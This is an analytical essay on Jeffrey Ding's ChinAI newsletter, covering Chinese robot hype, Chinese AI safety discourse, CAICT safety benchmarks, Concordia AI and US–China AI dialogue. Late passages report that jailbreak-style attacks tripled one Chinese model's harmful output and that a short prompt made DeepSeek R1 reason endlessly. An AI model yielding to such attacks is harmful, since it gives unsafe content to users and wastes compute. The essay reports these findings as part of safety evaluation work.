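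In issue 372, from August 2026, Ding used the *LatePost* translation to answer his audiences' objection about Chinese robots. *LatePost*'s reporters learned that a robot from a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan had spent 15 minutes failing to fold a towel for potential investors. They watched another robot take 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a bin.

The financial evidence in Ding's summary is stronger. Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker that had just listed in Shanghai, earned more than 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from research and less than 10 per cent from industrial uses, and half of that industrial revenue came from corporate tours. Some of the research customers are data-collection centres, which buy robots, record their movements and try to sell the recordings to robot companies. State-owned firms often own a share of the robot maker, help run the centre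 and buy the robots. One centre couldn't recover its costs fast enough and sold some of its robots to schools.

This is evidence that demand for the new robots is weaker than their makers' valuations suggest. It doesn't show that China is behind, because American robots may be just as slow and their makers just as overvalued. It also doesn't cover conventional factory robots, and China has for years installed more of those than any other country. Ding also relied heavily on the towel anecdote, even though he had just mocked his critics for relying on "vibes and anecdotes".

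*LatePost* is typical of the sources behind Ding's sceptical issues. Li Guofei wrote about Tencent from an investor's perspective, Huxiu covers business, and many other features come from the technology press or industry reports. Journalists who write for investors look for inflated revenue and idle equipment, and are good at finding them. A newsletter that translates their work will regularly make Chinese AI look less impressive, even if its editor doesn't intend it to. Ding's method doesn't correct for this, because he told McKinsey that he translates pieces he "really enjoyed reading that week", which is a good way to make a newsletter worth reading but doesn't produce a representative sample.

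The effect is easy to exaggerate, though. Only one of the twelve issues on the archive page in June 2026 had a title suggesting hype or failure in Chinese industry. Two were about DeepSeek, one about Huawei's software for AI chips, and one about surveillance in Chinese universities. Western readers also get plenty of the opposite bias from Chinese state media and American companies that want contracts or chip controls, so a sceptical source may leave them better informed overall.

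The larger gap is in what business journalists can't see or can't print. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but a subscriber is unlikely to learn from *LatePost* how well that works.

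## Whether it helped discussion of AI safety with China

Ding has also argued for years against the belief that nobody in China discusses or cares about AI safety. In his 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, he listed it as a myth alongside the idea that China was winning an AI arms race. The belief matters because a safety agreement requires both sides to give something up, such as speed or secrecy. A government that expects its rival to ignore the danger has little reason to do this, and may conclude that it has to win the race instead. If influential people in China share some of the same worries, other governments at least have someone to negotiate with.

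### Two podcasts

Ding made his case to people who already worried about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) is an interview for a podcast on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ding discussed Chinese texts that few Western readers knew. China's 2017 national AI plan has passages on ethics, including worries about alienation between humans and robots. Zhou Zhi-Hua, who runs a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University, had written an essay saying that researchers shouldn't even touch "strong AI". Ding said that nobody had really looked at the essay before he and his colleagues found it, and that he had "updated significantly" once he started reading more. This is the clearest case on record of Chinese sources changing someone's mind about Chinese AI safety, but that person was Ding,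 the translator.

Ding gave more examples in Wiblin and Harris's *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong about both* (2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Tencent and CAICT book that led to ChinAI contains a breakdown of the Asilomar principles, well-known guidelines for safe and beneficial AI from a 2017 conference in California. Wiblin, the host, replied that the conversation in China "might actually not be that different". His reaction is slim evidence of wider influence, but the interview did give listeners names and documents to look up.

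Ding told Wiblin that Chinese censorship prevented discussion of facial recognition aimed at ethnic minorities, and that the Chinese debate about AI safety was less mature than the one in Britain and America. On the earlier podcast he said that statements of principle "don't have teeth" unless somebody enforces them and pays for research. He expected Tencent and Baidu to pursue profits behind the scenes, as he thought Google and Microsoft did.

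The earlier interview also shows how a translation can mislead. *The Bostrom of China?*, issue 14 of the newsletter, was devoted entirely to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Its title, from mid-2018, compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who made superintelligence a serious topic in the West. A year later Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute's host, asked Ding about "the Nick Bostrom of China", got Zhao's name wrong, and wondered how large the Chinese superintelligence scene was. Ding answered that the label was mostly a headline to attract readers, and that he hadn't followed up on Zhao. Perry had taken the comparison from Ding's earlier podcast appearances, so he may never have seen the essay.

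### What the safety translations contain

ChinAI's translations on AI safety are not limited to work by philosophers. Toner's 2019 translation of Yi Zeng on value alignment gave English readers an early introduction to a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who later became influential. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes his career since. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks, signed the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and now directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

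ChinAI's 2024 translation *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* introduced a report that Tencent's in-house think tank wrote with two university groups, a Tencent security laboratory and the team behind Hunyuan, Tencent's large model. Ding covered the part on value alignment in a separate issue, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*. English readers could learn from the two issues that people at a large Chinese developer knew about the alignment problem and were writing about it. This doesn't establish whether Tencent trains Hunyuan any differently as a result.

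By 2025 Ding was checking whether Chinese organisations had kept up their safety work. ChinAI issue 315, *Abandoned?*, covers three benchmarks (standard sets of tests) that he had followed since their launch.

| Benchmark | Developer | Launch | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | No update since January 2024 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT, with an industry alliance | April 2024 | New results every quarter |
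| Flames | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | No update since December 2023 |

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because he might have missed something and developers can run some of the tests themselves. The result was still unflattering, and it was useful to anyone planning joint work. Researchers had named both CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab among the most promising Chinese counterparts to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023.

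In issue 315, Jeffrey Ding mistakenly reported that CAICT's safety tests were shrinking. He wrote that the first round, in April 2024, had covered such things as a model's "appeal for power", while the results for early 2025 dealt only with hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. He repeated the claim early in 2026, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. He corrected it that March in issue 351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, acknowledging that CAICT had also been testing how safely models write code. Subscribers who missed the correction would underestimate how much safety testing CAICT does.

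The coding tests covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It also reported that attacks designed to draw out harmful content tripled the rate at which one Chinese reasoning model produced it. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. CAICT did not name the models in most of its results, so foreign readers usually cannot tell which Chinese models it found unsafe.

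These reports also show how closely Chinese specialists follow foreign work. The report in the earlier 2026 issue, written by people from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, cites German research on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and Stanford's AI Index, and lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Ding's readers had voted overwhelmingly for this report and also picked the subject of issue 351, so at least the subscribers who vote want this kind of material.

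The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Ding translates it as "safety/security", which is clumsy but more accurate than a smoother translation. The word can refer to a model escaping human control, to hacking, or to politically unwelcome text. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found "sensitive categories" in 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes, they called it a new kind of "content security risk". An American negotiator who reads only that Beijing takes AI safety seriously may be thinking of a different risk from the one Beijing means.

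### Concordia's larger role

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, is a better source than ChinAI for anyone who wants to follow the subject closely. It covers little else, while only one of the twelve ChinAI issues that Ding published between early March and the start of June 2026 has AI safety in its title. Concordia seems to have reported on the CAICT study behind issue 351 before Ding did. It also reported that CAICT ranks loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority, which Ding's summary omits and which may be the most important fact in the study for a Western reader worried about catastrophe. In February 2026 CAICT overhauled its benchmark and extended it to frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. A later issue of AI Safety in China covers the change, which Ding left out of his issue on CAICT's tests five weeks afterwards.

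Ding sends his readers to Concordia himself. He recommended its newsletter in issue 315, having used it for background on CAICT's benchmark.

Concordia also takes part in the diplomacy. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and shared Concordia's first report on Chinese AI safety with other guests. The organisation has briefed more than a dozen institutions on that report, including Brookings and Google DeepMind. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the summit to establish what scientists agree on. ChinAI has no comparable record, although Tse once worked with Ding on a translation of an essay by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, who suggested in it that AI, like an invasion from Mars, could unite China, the United States and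 Russia.

### Looking for a link to cooperation

No dialogue or agreement between the US and China can be traced to ChinAI, though the two governments have cooperated somewhat on AI. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists what they had done by January 2025. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could do serious harm, and had supported UN resolutions on AI. They had also held one round of official talks and agreed to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons.

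*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin School, is the closest thing to a link between ChinAI and discussion of AI safety with China. Ding is one of its eight authors, and the first author, Saad Siddiqui, had already written for ChinAI. But the Chinese government documents used in the version published that May came from a Concordia report and a policy database, not from ChinAI. The newsletter may have contributed by helping to bring the authors together, but the paper only recommends topics for talks.

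Singer and colleagues cite ChinAI in their paper on the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. In a box on four people behind the association, one of the 21 notes cites ChinAI's translation of Fu Ying for her 2019 principle that AI should be safe and controllable. The translation was still useful after more than five years, but only for this one detail. The paper also draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

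Their account suggests that ChinAI, which carries ideas out of China rather than into it, played little part in the association's creation. In that account, well-connected Chinese experts met foreign colleagues at Bletchley and elsewhere, saw Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and wanted one of their own.

Official talks were back on the agenda in the summer of 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing that May. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel", which he considered modest but vital. If this means that each country works on safety at home, each will need to know what the other is doing, and translated test results could be valuable. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that Fu Ying leads, proposed organising the talks around the risk categories of the International AI Safety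 Report, which both sides already have in English, and starting with the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

The lack of a visible link isn't strong evidence that there is none. Much of the contact between the countries happens in unofficial "Track II" meetings of academics and former officials, and Ding told Wiblin and Harris that the press ignores these because a pleasant meeting doesn't make headlines. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* polled people who had taken part in official and unofficial dialogues, asking them to rate twelve possible topics. A similar poll about what participants read beforehand would be the most direct test of ChinAI's role.

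If ChinAI changed minds on this subject, it probably did so before 2023, among the AI governance researchers who read it and listened to those podcasts. That year, prominent Chinese scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration. After that, Western readers could learn from ordinary newspapers that some people in China were worried about AI safety.

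### Documents and conduct

A sceptic could doubt that these translations matter, because published reports may not show what companies or the state actually do. A good deal of evidence supports that doubt. CSET's December 2025 overview, *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, found that the national standards mainly reflect the leadership's fear of content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET couldn't tell how far companies would follow the standards in the rush to release new models, and noted that the standards body had become less transparent.

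AI Safety in China (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, endorsed a set of safety commitments early in 2025. Ding also covered the commitments in ChinAI, and he has since co-written a paper on industry associations, the kind of body that organised them. But endorsing the commitments shows only that a company was willing to make a promise, perhaps because a ministry guides the association that asked for it.

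There are similar reasons to doubt the new safety association. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

This last detail is also an argument for ChinAI. Most of what Ding translates is by Chinese authors writing for Chinese readers, so it is less likely to be meant to impress foreigners than an English website or a summit speech. CAICT had little to gain abroad by reporting that two leading Chinese models were high risk. Chinese authors can still leave out whatever they prefer to hide, and the documents contain very little about military AI.

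In May 2026 the technology blog Interconnected published an account of a nine-day trip by American and British writers and researchers to visit Chinese AI laboratories. Its author, who calls ChinAI "inimitable", met people from 11 organisations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. Few of the young researchers he met thought much about how their work might affect society, whereas many of their Western counterparts worry about it and some lobby politicians. Several defined AGI as the point when AI could replace them, and seemed cheerful about it. They agreed that AI should be safe but thought that ensuring this was the government's job. The author believes they see little point in dwelling on such questions because ordinary researchers in China have no way to influence policy.

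These were brief conversations with busy hosts, many of them doctoral students on long internships, who may not have wanted to discuss politics with foreign visitors. Ding claimed only that some people in China discuss AI safety, so the conversations don't refute him. But he cited mostly professors, philosophers and think tank staff, and the trip suggests that their concerns have had limited influence on the people who build the models.

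It is also unclear whether the government is doing the job these researchers leave to it. In issue 351, ChinAI linked to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who directs an institute of AI governance. According to Ding's summary, China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."
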